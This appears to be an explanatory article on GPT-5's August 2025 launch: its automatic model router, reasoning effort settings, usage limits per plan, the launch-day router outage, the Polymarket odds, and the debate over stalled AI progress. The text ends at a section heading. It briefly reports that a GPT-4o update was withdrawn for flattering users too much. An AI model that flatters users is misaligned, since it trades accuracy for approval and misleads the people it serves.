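# GPT-5's automatic model router and reasoning effort, and how they shaped judgments of AI progress

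## GPT-5, reasoning models and the claim that progress had stalled

GPT-5 is a group of large language models, programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 and offered it to all 700 million users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT5* (2025). Until then, paying users had picked a model from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router, the part of ChatGPT that decides for each message whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. Within days people were arguing over whether the release showed that AI progress had stalled, and many of them had used different models under the same name.

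### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time

Developers build a model like GPT-5 in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large collection of text. Nobody marks its answers as good or bad during this stage. It picks up grammar, facts and some skill at solving problems because all of these help with prediction. The training that follows is called post-training, and for years it used far less computation, or compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio at about 100 units of pretraining compute to one unit of post-training compute.

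Around September 2024 that balance began to shift. Developers found a productive way to put much more compute into post-training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. In the simplest case, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times and writes out its working. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and training then makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model to report on its training and safety tests, describes models that learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. These models, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had names beginning with "o", such as o1, o3 and o4-mini.

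Every token takes computation, so a model that writes a 3,000-token chain of thought before a 100-token answer uses about thirty times as much computation as one that gives the same answer directly. The computation a model uses while answering a question is called inference-time compute, and a company pays for it with every question, not just once as with a training run. OpenAI lets developers control it through reasoning effort, a setting with four levels for GPT-5: minimal, low, medium and high.

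The equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 shows the difference between answering at once and working through a problem. A model that answers at once has to produce the result with no intermediate step, and the digits are misleading because 11 looks bigger than 9. A model that writes out its working can turn 5.9 into 5.90, subtract 5.11 to get 0.79, and check that 5.11 and 0.79 add up to 5.90. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that when a researcher gave GPT-5 inside Microsoft 365 the near-identical 10.9 = x + 10.11, it quickly answered −0.21, which is too low by exactly 1.

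In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, one user put the 5.9 question fifty times to each of several GPT-5 models. The fast model got it right 4 times, the reasoning model at minimal effort 47 times, and two smaller reasoning models all 50 times. This is one person's test of one sum, and the results depended on formatting. The same user found that the fast model's score could rise to about 45% when the prompt ran on a single line. Another user reported that the fast model succeeded when given 5.90 instead of 5.9, a conversion that is normally part of working the sum out in writing. A reasoning model does very little thinking at minimal effort, so some of its advantage probably came from its training rather than from the time it spent on the question.

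### The old menu and what OpenAI promised

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose between quick and slow answers themselves. The default model was GPT-4o, which was fast. On 16 April, OpenAI added o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high (o4-mini at a higher effort) to the menu for subscribers (*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI, 2025). Free users could use o4-mini by pressing a "Think" button before sending a message. *New OpenAI guide helps users pick the right ChatGPT model* (Gülen, 2025) reported that by early May subscribers could choose among GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.5. The names gave users little help, since GPT-4o and o4-mini sound closely related but are different kinds of model, and OpenAI had to publish a guide on when to use each one. The menu did, however, show users which model they were using.

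Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised to get rid of the model picker. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote on 12 February 2025, in a roadmap that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought. GPT-5 would then combine the GPT and o lines in a system that could detect when a question needed long thought, and OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately. Free users would get unlimited use of GPT-5 at a "standard intelligence setting" and subscribers a higher one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is finally going to make ChatGPT a lot less confusing*. In April, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts, Altman announced a further delay to GPT-5, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini as separate models after all.

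OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents GPT-5 as "one unified system" that applies reasoning whenever an answer would benefit from it, and calls the release "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default for signed-in users. The post also briefly mentions that the system still consisted of separate models, which OpenAI hoped to merge in the near future.

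### The claim that progress had stalled

The claim that AI progress was stalling is older than GPT-5. Six months before the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that about half a trillion dollars had been spent on the premise that scale alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work), and that this premise had failed. Others reached a similar conclusion from the economics of computation.

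Every leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from using more data and more compute in pretraining. By 2024 this approach was failing. OpenAI had run into a "data wall", according to a launch-day report in Daily Sabah, and GPT-4.5, its largest attempt, had not improved enough to be called GPT-5. Scores kept rising after that mainly because reasoning models spent longer on each question. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that such gains are expensive. On the tests Ord examined, each further equal step in the score required multiplying the length of the chain of thought, and the extra computation is needed every time somebody uses the model. Later that month, Ord concluded in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that growth in compute would bring less progress than people had come to expect. Marcus's complaint adds to this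 argument. If the models still break the rules of chess and struggle with problems unlike those in their training data, then longer thinking has raised scores without fixing the underlying weakness.

This is a serious argument, but it combines two separate claims. The first, that companies had stopped enlarging pretraining at the old pace, is largely right. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas a new generation would previously have used about a hundred times more. The second claim, that the models had stopped getting much better, follows from the first only if every other way of improving them is weak or ruinously expensive.

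The critics' case is weaker here. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the compute for post-training had become at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, and post-training had started from so small a base that tripling it cost little. On that account, companies turned away from pretraining because post-training gave them more improvement for the money, and they would return to pretraining once that was no longer true. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to Ord's argument about costs. It argues that a model naturally uses more tokens on a larger job, just as a person would need more hours, so the relevant measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge. If a new model does better work at the same fraction, the gain did not come from buying more thinking time.

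Later events also count against the stronger claim. In January 2026 Willison described OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in the last weeks of 2025, as an inflection point when many much harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. That is one programmer's judgment, but it came less than five months after the GPT-5 launch, and GPT-5.2 was a direct successor to GPT-5.

### Why the launch became a test

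The number in GPT-5's name did much to shape how people judged the model. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole number, and people who followed the field had come to treat the number as a unit of progress. Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that in 2023 it was natural to expect OpenAI to make GPT-4 bigger and call the result GPT-5. Keeping to the trend would have required about 10^27 arithmetic operations for pretraining, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates to repeating GPT-2's full training run a million times.

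The long wait for GPT-5 raised expectations. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and some people had expected its successor as early as that November. Shortly before the release, Reuters' *OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* said users would check whether the improvement matched OpenAI's earlier ones. It quoted two early testers who were impressed by the model's coding and mathematics but thought the leap was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The largest technology companies were meanwhile planning to invest nearly $400 billion, much of it based on the scaling idea. Altman did nothing to lower expectations. On launch day he told reporters that staying at the frontier meant relentless scaling, according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025). On the livestream he likened GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-5 to a "legitimate PhD level expert". Two days later Marcus,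 in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, quoted that line and called the model "just the latest incremental advance".

GPT-5's launch was a poor test of scaling, because Epoch AI thinks it very likely that the model took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 did. A disappointing GPT-5 therefore could not show that a hundredfold increase in pretraining would disappoint, since nobody had tried one. A critic can fairly reply that OpenAI would have built a larger model if it had expected one to be worth the money. Epoch AI's answer is that competition left OpenAI short of time, and that the new post-training methods were not yet ready for a model as large as GPT-4.5. Both explanations fit the public facts, and users' impressions of ChatGPT do little to show which is right.

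### Several models under one name

Another problem with those impressions was that "GPT-5" referred to more than one model. OpenAI's system card lists six successors to six earlier models. The right-hand column below adds a description of each one.

| Earlier model | GPT-5 successor | What the successor was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | The fast model in ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | A smaller fast model, for use after a usage limit |
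| OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking | The reasoning model |
| OpenAI o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A smaller reasoning model |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | The smallest reasoning model, for developers only |
| OpenAI o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | The reasoning model with extra computation in parallel |

The last entry in the list is a setting of gpt-5-thinking, not a separate model. GPT-4.1-nano was a fast model, but its successor is a reasoning model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 and the full-size GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, but neither has a successor in the list, so subscribers who had relied on one of them had no obvious counterpart to compare it with.

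OpenAI's own figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the choice of comparison matters. Without web search, GPT-4o answered 44% correctly and gpt-5-main 46%. For o3 the figure was 54%, and for gpt-5-thinking 55%. Compare each model with its official successor and almost nothing has changed. Now suppose a subscriber had used o3 for everything, and the router sent the same questions to the fast model. Accuracy would fall from 54% to 46%. A free user accustomed to GPT-4o, whose questions happened to reach the reasoning model, would see it climb from 44% to 55%. One would report that GPT-5 was a step backwards and the other that it was a clear advance, and both would be describing their own experience accurately. (ChatGPT normally has web search available, so real users would not have seen exactly these numbers.)

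OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning models, with no router in between, through the API, the interface that lets other software call a model. A benchmark table that lists "GPT-5" therefore usually means the reasoning model at some stated effort, whereas in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's launch post, the fast model answers most questions. The scores in that post come from runs at high reasoning effort, which a note there describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted by Willison (2025) two days after the launch, complained that a person asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the system might switch between them within a conversation.

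## How the router chose a model and what each plan allowed

The router caused the switches within a conversation that Mollick complained about. Nearly everything OpenAI published at launch about how the router worked was in one short paragraph of its launch post, which the system card repeated almost word for word.

### From message to model

A house buyer might ask ChatGPT which of two thirty-year, $300,000 mortgages is cheaper if they sell the house after seven years. One lender charges 6% interest and $6,000 in fees, and the other charges 6.25% and no fees. The 6.25% loan is cheaper by roughly $700, because the lower rate saves only about $5,300 in interest over seven years, which is less than the fees. The 6% loan is the obvious choice, and it would be cheaper by about $11,000 over the full thirty years. To answer correctly, a model has to work out the monthly payment and remaining balance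 for each loan. A reasoning model would normally write out those steps, while a fast model may skip them.

The router uses four signals to pick a model before either one starts on the question. Conversation type is the broadest. OpenAI did not list the types, but a debugging session and a chat about dinner presumably count as different ones. Complexity is an estimate of how hard the request is, which is difficult to judge from a message as short as the mortgage question or 5.9 = x + 5.11. Tool needs are whatever the answer requires beyond writing text, such as a web search for current interest rates or a calculation in code. Explicit intent means that the user has asked for reasoning outright, as in OpenAI's example, "think hard about this".

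The phrase seems to have guaranteed reasoning rather than just encouraging it. OpenAI told paying users that typing it would ensure reasoning. Elaine Ya Le, an OpenAI researcher, said much the same in a question session on Reddit, according to PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users*. Without the phrase, the buyer depended on the router's estimate of how hard the question was. The router also chose a model separately for each message, so a follow-up about selling after four years might go to a different model from the original question.

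Once a user reached a usage limit, according to the launch post, a mini version of each model would handle the remaining messages. The loss in accuracy depended on the question. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, the mini reasoning model scored 91.1% at high effort and the full one 94.6%. On SimpleQA without web search, the mini model got 22% right, against the full model's 55%. A buyer who fell back to the mini reasoning model might still get the right mortgage sum, but would have more reason to doubt its answer about local property tax.

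### What the router learned from

OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switch models, how often people prefer one response to another, and measured correctness. Each signal is reasonable to learn from but could also mislead the router.

When a subscriber finds a quick answer shallow and asks again with the reasoning model, that is good evidence that the router should have sent the first message there. But this evidence comes only from people who noticed a problem and were able to switch. A home buyer who believes a wrong answer about a mortgage does nothing, just like a satisfied user. Free users had no model picker at launch, so they could contribute little evidence of this kind, and subscribers with a weekly allowance of reasoning messages had a reason to save them. A switch from reasoning to fast may only mean that the user was tired of waiting.

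Preference rates have a different weakness, because people's preferences mix accuracy with tone, length and speed. OpenAI saw approval diverge from quality in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update for flattering users too much, and its GPT-5 launch post conceded that making a model less flattering can lower user satisfaction. For a router, the preference for speed is probably the bigger problem. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of a later model, GPT-5.2, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). A router that learned from the same preference would use the slower model less often, even on questions where its answer was more accurate.

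Correctness avoids that problem, but it has to be measurable. Mathematical answers can be checked and code can be tested, but there is no comparable check for advice on whether to buy a house. A router that learned mainly from checkable questions might escalate whatever resembles an exam question and underrate the difficulty of advice or planning. OpenAI did not explain how it measured correctness for the router. For a separate test of factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations, it used a language model with web access as the grader, which agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

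If the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one on nearly every question, a router trained only on correctness would send nearly every question to the reasoning model. OpenAI said that the fast model answered most questions, so something else was restricting use of the reasoning model, whether users' impatience, the cost of the computation or a limit that OpenAI set by hand.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

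*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose, along with the models' architecture and the training data. The launch documents also omit how the router weighed its signals, whether it applied the same rule on every plan, and how much reasoning effort the reasoning model used after the router selected it. These omissions make judgments of GPT-5 harder to interpret, because two subscribers whose questions both reached the reasoning model may have received different amounts of reasoning.

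On 8 August, the day after a fault disabled the router for part of launch day, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was making "some interventions to how the decision boundary works" so that people would get the right model more often. A decision boundary separates the messages a system sorts one way from those it sorts the other. OpenAI could evidently move this boundary quickly and deliberately. The default mode may therefore have escalated different messages on 7 August than on 9 August, even with the same models behind it.

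The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests towards cheaper models. Cost is not among the four signals, but this is weak evidence against the suspicion, because the published list was either incomplete or very loosely worded. On 3 October OpenAI said it had been using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. That could fall under "conversation type", though few readers of the August paragraph would have guessed it. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in August, so it had a motive to send few requests to reasoning models. No published document shows whether it acted on that motive.

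### The router, the effort setting and GPT-5 pro

The amount of thinking behind a GPT-5 answer depended on the router, the effort setting or GPT-5 pro, which were available in different places to different people. Launch coverage, however, tended to describe GPT-5 as a single model that adjusts itself. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), for example, called it "smart enough to adapt its approach based on the prompt".

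The router existed only in ChatGPT. In the API, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) explains, the reasoning model came in three sizes, gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, and developers set its reasoning effort themselves. Earlier models already offered low, medium and high effort, and OpenAI added minimal with GPT-5. The default was medium. A separate verbosity setting changed the length of the answer, not the amount of reasoning before it.

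OpenAI advised developers to experiment with reasoning effort, because raising it helps some tasks much more than others. Going above low effort added several percentage points on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about scientific charts, but little on finding a passage in a long document.

OpenAI stated that GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and ChatGPT's fast model were different models. Developers could use the fast model as gpt-5-chat-latest, at the same price per token as gpt-5. In the forum thread *GPT-5 vs GPT-5 Chat, what's the difference?*, one developer reported that the fast model never seemed to stop and reason, and that changing the effort setting made no difference. Benchmark scores for GPT-5 at minimal effort therefore don't measure the quality of ChatGPT's fast model.

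Users had to select GPT-5 pro themselves because the router, as OpenAI described it, chose only between the fast model and the reasoning model. OpenAI reported that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro to the ordinary reasoning model 67.8% of the time on more than 1,000 work-related prompts, and that it made 22% fewer major errors. It also scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, which OpenAI advertised as a record. The reasoning model scored 85.7% at high effort.

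At launch, only the Pro plan and Team, a plan for small organisations, included GPT-5 pro. Plus subscribers saw it greyed out in the menu. Altman said that OpenAI wanted to offer it to them but lacked the computing capacity, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). Some of the best results in the launch post thus came from a model that most ChatGPT users could not try.

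### The limits on each plan

OpenAI published the launch limits in a help article that it has since rewritten for a later model. In the current version, OpenAI gives no number for Free accounts and says their limits can vary with the market, system conditions and individual usage. BGR copied the original figures on launch day, and the table combines them with OpenAI's changes to the Plus limits over the following week.

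| Plan | From (2025) | Messages before the mini fallback | Messages to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 7 August | 10 every 5 hours | 1 a day |
| Plus | 7 August | 80 every 3 hours | 200 a week, when the user selects it |
| Plus | 12 August | 160 every 3 hours | 3,000 a week, when the user selects it |
| Team | 7 August | No limit | No limit |
| Pro | 7 August | No limit | No limit |

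Plans listed as "no limit" still had rules against abuse, such as sharing an account or extracting data automatically. The entry for Team is uncertain, because BGR reported the following week that Team users who selected the reasoning model manually had the 3,000 cap. According to OpenAI, Enterprise customers got GPT-5 a week after everyone else, also with unlimited messages. OpenAI launched the cheaper Go plan in India on 18 August.

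The Plus cap applied only to messages for which the subscriber had picked GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, from the menu. Automatic switches to reasoning did not count towards the cap and continued after the subscriber had reached it. Eric Mitchell, an OpenAI researcher, could therefore tell Reddit users that the company "definitely" intended Plus subscribers to have unlimited access to reasoning. But after reaching the cap, a subscriber who wanted reasoning on a particular question had to rely on the router to choose it, unless they knew to type "think hard".

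Many subscribers saw the limit of 200 messages a week as a cut. Android Authority listed the earlier limits as 100 messages a week with o3, 100 a day with o4-mini-high and 300 a day with o4-mini, a total of 2,900 reasoning messages a week. This contradicts Neowin's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT changes following user feedback*, which reported that subscribers had previously had unlimited access to o3 and o4-mini. The new cap was double the allowance for o3, the model GPT-5 Thinking directly replaced, but it removed about 93% of the reasoning messages that a subscriber could be sure of getting across all three models.

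According to BGR, existing chats that had used o3 continued with GPT-5 Thinking, but those that had used o4-mini or o4-mini-high continued with GPT-5 in its default mode. A subscriber who had chosen o4-mini for a long project could therefore return to it and get an answer from the fast model.

OpenAI raised the limits in steps. On 8 August Altman promised to double them for Plus once the rollout was complete, and by the next day Plus and Team had double limits for the weekend (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps*, 2025). On 10 August, after more complaints, he announced a much larger allowance for reasoning (TechRadar, *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit*). The 12 August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists the new limit as 3,000 reasoning messages a week, after which a smaller reasoning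 model took over. Until then, Plus subscribers who used up their 200 messages could not select a reasoning model, although the launch post had described a mini version of each model.

The new cap slightly exceeded the old total for all three reasoning models, and every message now went to the strongest reasoning model on the Plus plan. The Decoder reported that OpenAI called the increase temporary. Free users got no increase. Altman said that OpenAI would first give paying users more usage, then meet growing demand from developers, and only then improve the free tier.

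### The delay for free users

OpenAI also said in its launch post that full reasoning capabilities might take a few days to reach free users. A separate social media announcement gave the same estimate for the rollout of GPT-5 itself to all free accounts. On launch day, a free user might therefore have found the old default model, or GPT-5 with little or no reasoning.

Paying users also had to wait for GPT-5. Altman reported on 7 August that it had reached 20% of them, and BGR's writer, a Plus subscriber, had it on a phone but not yet on the web. OpenAI confirmed by 9 August that the rollout was complete on Free, Plus, Team and Pro. It did not say whether this included full reasoning for free users, and it never defined "full". This makes it especially hard to tell which model a free user was judging that first weekend.

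### One question on three accounts

Under the launch limits, the mortgage question could take quite different routes depending on who asked it.

A Free user who had sent ten messages within five hours would get answers from GPT-5 mini. Even if the router classified a question as hard, it could not use the full reasoning model under the ordinary allowance. The user might still have had the day's single reasoning message, if full reasoning had reached the account by then. Otherwise, the user had to accept the smaller model's answer or wait for the five hours to pass.

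A Plus subscriber in the default mode would depend on the router to choose the model. If the router detected that the short question required a calculation, the reasoning model would answer without using any of the subscriber's 200 messages. If it classified the question as everyday money advice, the fast model would answer, perhaps recommending the lower rate. In the first days, the subscriber would also have had trouble telling which model had replied. Altman promised on 8 August to make this clearer, and by the following week ChatGPT showed the model's name when a user hovered over the regenerate button.

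A Plus subscriber who selected GPT-5 Thinking was sure to get the reasoning model, but not a particular level of effort, and each message counted toward a limit of 200 a week. That averages about 28 a day, so someone who used ChatGPT for work could run out before the week ended. The menu option would then stop working until the limit reset, and the router would again decide how to handle hard questions.

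## The router failure of 7 August 2025

ChatGPT's default mode depended on the router, which did not work for part of launch day. Sam Altman disclosed the failure on 8 August in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced in full. Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher", his term for the router, had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day", and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout, bringing 4o back* reports that on Reddit the same day he called the failure "a sev", engineers' shorthand for a serious incident. If he was right, some early judgments of GPT-5 reflected a fault that lasted less than a day.

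### From the livestream to the repairs

The livestream's start time comes from *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. The error times for 7 August come from IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's status log that appears to use UTC. The table converts them to Pacific time. OpenAI's status page lists a second set of errors, on 8 August, in a separate entry, *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5* (2025).

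| When (Pacific time) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, 10:00 am | The livestream begins | *Release of GPT-5* |
| 7 August, hours unknown | The router is out of action | Willison |
| 7 August, 4:32 pm | OpenAI reports raised error rates in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5 | IsDown |
| 7 August, 6:10 pm | OpenAI has applied a fix for the errors and is watching the recovery | IsDown |
| 8 August, for about four hours | Some users get rate-limit or "model not found" errors | OpenAI |
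| 8 August | Altman announces that GPT-5 "will seem smarter starting today" | Willison |
| 9 August | OpenAI completes the rollout and puts GPT-5 Thinking in the main model menu | The Decoder |

In his post of 8 August, Altman also promised that OpenAI would adjust the router's decision boundary so that people got the right model more often, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking by hand. OpenAI changed the display within a day, as the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025). It also made manual selection easier by giving GPT-5 Thinking a new place in the menu, and a few days later it replaced that menu with a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking. The change to the decision boundary is harder to check because Altman did not say which way the boundary had moved. A change meant to make GPT-5 seem smarter presumably sent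 more messages to the reasoning model.

### What Altman left out

Altman did not say when the outage started or ended, or how many users or messages it affected. The errors in the status log may be the same incident, since IsDown gives their length as about six hours, which would fit his phrase "chunk of the day". But the log entry does not mention the router, and it describes failed conversations, whereas Altman described answers that arrived but were poor. One fault could have caused both problems, or two faults could have occurred on the same busy day, when API traffic was doubling.

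Altman also did not say where ChatGPT sent messages while the router was down. It could have sent them all to the fast model, one of the mini models, or the reasoning model. Using the reasoning model would have made GPT-5 slow and expensive to run, but few people would have called it dumber, so ChatGPT probably used one of the weaker models. Axios, in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, took him to mean that some queries had not properly reached the reasoning model.

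Ars Technica's *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reported that the router consistently chose less capable models unless users typed phrases like "think harder". If that describes the outage, part of the router was still working, because it could act on explicit requests. But it may equally describe the router's normal behavior, since the fast model was supposed to answer most questions anyway.

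### Testing the explanation

The claim that GPT-5 seemed worse because the router was broken rests on four premises:

- The router was out of action for part of 7 August.
- During that time, hard questions went to a weaker model than a working router would have chosen.
- The people who complained had been using ChatGPT's default mode during those hours.
- With a working router, they would have got good answers.

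There is little reason to doubt that the router failed. Altman's statement is the only evidence, but it is specific, it was embarrassing to make the day after a launch, and hundreds of OpenAI staff would have known if it was false. The premise about weaker models is a reasonable inference.

The premise that the people complaining had used the broken router is much weaker. Altman put GPT-5's reach on 7 August at 20% of paying users, so most subscribers could not have used the router that day, even if it was down the whole time. Free users who had read OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 was "available to all users" may have blamed GPT-5 for the old model's answers. Others were reacting to screenshots of failures, which can reach many thousands of people who have never used the model.

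Some complaints came from people whose questions never passed through the router. Edwin Hayward, whose comments Mowshowitz collected, was writing code with GPT-5 through the API and compared it to a lottery, because sometimes a programming genius seemed to answer and sometimes a model that barely understood his code. He thought he could not control which he would get. This resembled complaints about the router, but the API had no router, so the unevenness must have had another cause, perhaps the model's ordinary variation between attempts. The mathematician Daniel Litt tried GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 pro for a couple of hours and found them at most very slightly better at mathematics than o3 and o3-pro. In one case GPT-5 pro cited a nonexistent paper to support a wrong answer. Another user gave up on GPT-5 in Cursor, a code editor, because it was too slow, whereas a fault that kept questions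 away from the reasoning model would be expected to make answers faster.

Comments by the developer Ben Hylak also supported OpenAI. He called GPT-5 "a fantastic model" when used with the right software around it, but ChatGPT "really bad right now". The outage would produce this contrast, but so would a fast model much weaker than the reasoning model. In that case, ChatGPT would have kept disappointing people after the repair.

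That possibility makes the last premise doubtful. VentureBeat listed 5.9 = x + 5.11 among the errors that users had posted, but the fast model usually got this problem wrong in the developer forum test, when there was no outage. A working router that sent it to the fast model would usually have produced the same mistake. Ethan Mollick gave ChatGPT a problem that it treated as easy about two-thirds of the time. A router that was completely down would not have escalated it the rest of the time, so this looks like the router's normal behaviour.

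Some of the most mocked examples probably had little to do with which model the router chose. Quartz described maps that labelled Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin". ChatGPT draws pictures with a separate image generator, and such generators were known to misspell labels.

If a working router would have sent one message in ten to the reasoning model, an outage that sent everything to the fast model would have changed one answer in ten. The share was probably higher among people trying out a new model, who tend to ask hard questions. They also tend to post the failures, so the outage could have hurt GPT-5's reputation more than it hurt the average answer, but only among people who had GPT-5, used the default mode and asked something that a working router would have recognised as hard.

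### Whether the complaints stopped

If the outage was the main cause of the complaints, they should have faded once OpenAI repaired the router. Nobody seems to have counted them, but many people were still unhappy. On 9 August The Decoder reported continuing pushback and a split among users over whether the standard GPT-5 model was better than GPT-4o. On 12 August Fortune (2025) quoted William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, who thought the core problem was that GPT-5 did not feel like a leap. "Four to five was not noticeably better," he said. Mowshowitz, who was broadly positive about the reasoning model, included the router among the causes of the confused reception and added that "even when not broken" it "doesn't work great".

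Even a sharp drop in complaints would have been hard to attribute to the router's repair, because in the same two days OpenAI restored GPT-4o to subscribers, doubled their limits, adjusted the router's decision boundary and finished giving GPT-5 to everyone. Most of these changes would have reduced complaints whether or not the router had failed, but finishing the rollout would have increased them because many more people now had access to GPT-5.

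The adjustment to the decision boundary is evidence against the simplest version of Altman's explanation. If the router had been choosing well until it broke, OpenAI would only have needed to switch it back on. OpenAI also changed how the router chose, so Altman was in effect conceding that it had sent some messages to the wrong model even when it was working.

### The Polymarket odds

The most quoted number from launch day came from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 75 cents implies roughly a 75% chance. According to Quartz, OpenAI's odds of having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% "in a single hour Thursday night". Quartz presented the drop as traders' judgment of GPT-5.

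The timing does little to connect the fall with the outage. The livestream began at 10 am Pacific time and had been over for hours by Thursday night, when some subscribers already had GPT-5. Evening on the US East Coast also overlapped with the errors in OpenAI's status log. But Quartz gave no time for the fall and Altman gave none for the outage, so the router may or may not have been working at the time of the fall.

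Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the terms of the contract. The winner would be the company whose model had the highest text score on LMArena at noon Eastern time on 31 August. On LMArena, people give a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. The contract used the scores with "style control" off, meaning without a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting that can win votes regardless of content. A tie would go to the company that came first alphabetically, so Google would win a tie with OpenAI.

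LMArena announced at launch that GPT-5 ranked first, with the highest score it had recorded. People had cast those votes before the public release, while the site was testing the model under the codename "summit", so the router failure on 7 August could not have lowered the score. Mowshowitz pointed out, however, that LMArena's default leaderboard has style control switched on. A trader who saw GPT-5 in first place there might have expected OpenAI to win the contract, and then found Google ahead under the contract's rules.

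Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5 had underperformed expectations, because traders had known the rules and still made OpenAI the favourite. That is fair for this one score, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 fell short by much. The contract pays the same whether the winner leads by one point or a hundred, so when scores are nearly tied, a small surprise can move the price from 75 cents to 14. Some traders may have sold because ChatGPT had given them poor answers that evening, but those who had read the terms had a better reason to sell.

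Google won the contract, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, so the traders who sold were right. OpenAI had repaired the router more than three weeks earlier.

### How much the outage explains

The outage probably explains some of the poor answers that ChatGPT subscribers received on 7 August, and perhaps a larger share of the screenshots that spread that day. It cannot explain the Polymarket fall, the complaints from people who used the API or chose GPT-5 Thinking, or the anger over GPT-4o and the usage limits. It also does little to explain the disappointment that lasted into the following week, when the router was running and most users had GPT-5 for the first time.

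OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, because engineers can fix a broken router overnight, and the fault leaves intact the claim that GPT-5 was the company's smartest model. On Reddit, Altman called the misdrawn charts in the livestream a "mega chart screwup", and at a dinner with reporters the following week he said that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", as Fortune reported. Both admissions concerned the launch rather than the model's capability. Altman's account of the outage did not include hourly counts of the messages that reached each model on 7 and 8 August, which would show how long the router was down and how many answers the failure affected.

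## What users and reviewers concluded, and which version they had used

Without OpenAI's message counts, nobody can say how many disappointed people had received answers from the weaker models. Published reviews allow a rougher check, because some reviewers named the model they had used. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) lists "people evaluating GPT-5 when they should have been evaluating GPT-5-Thinking" among several causes of GPT-5's poor reception. If that was the main cause, most praise should have come from people who used the reasoning model, and most complaints from people who did not.

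### Seven verdicts

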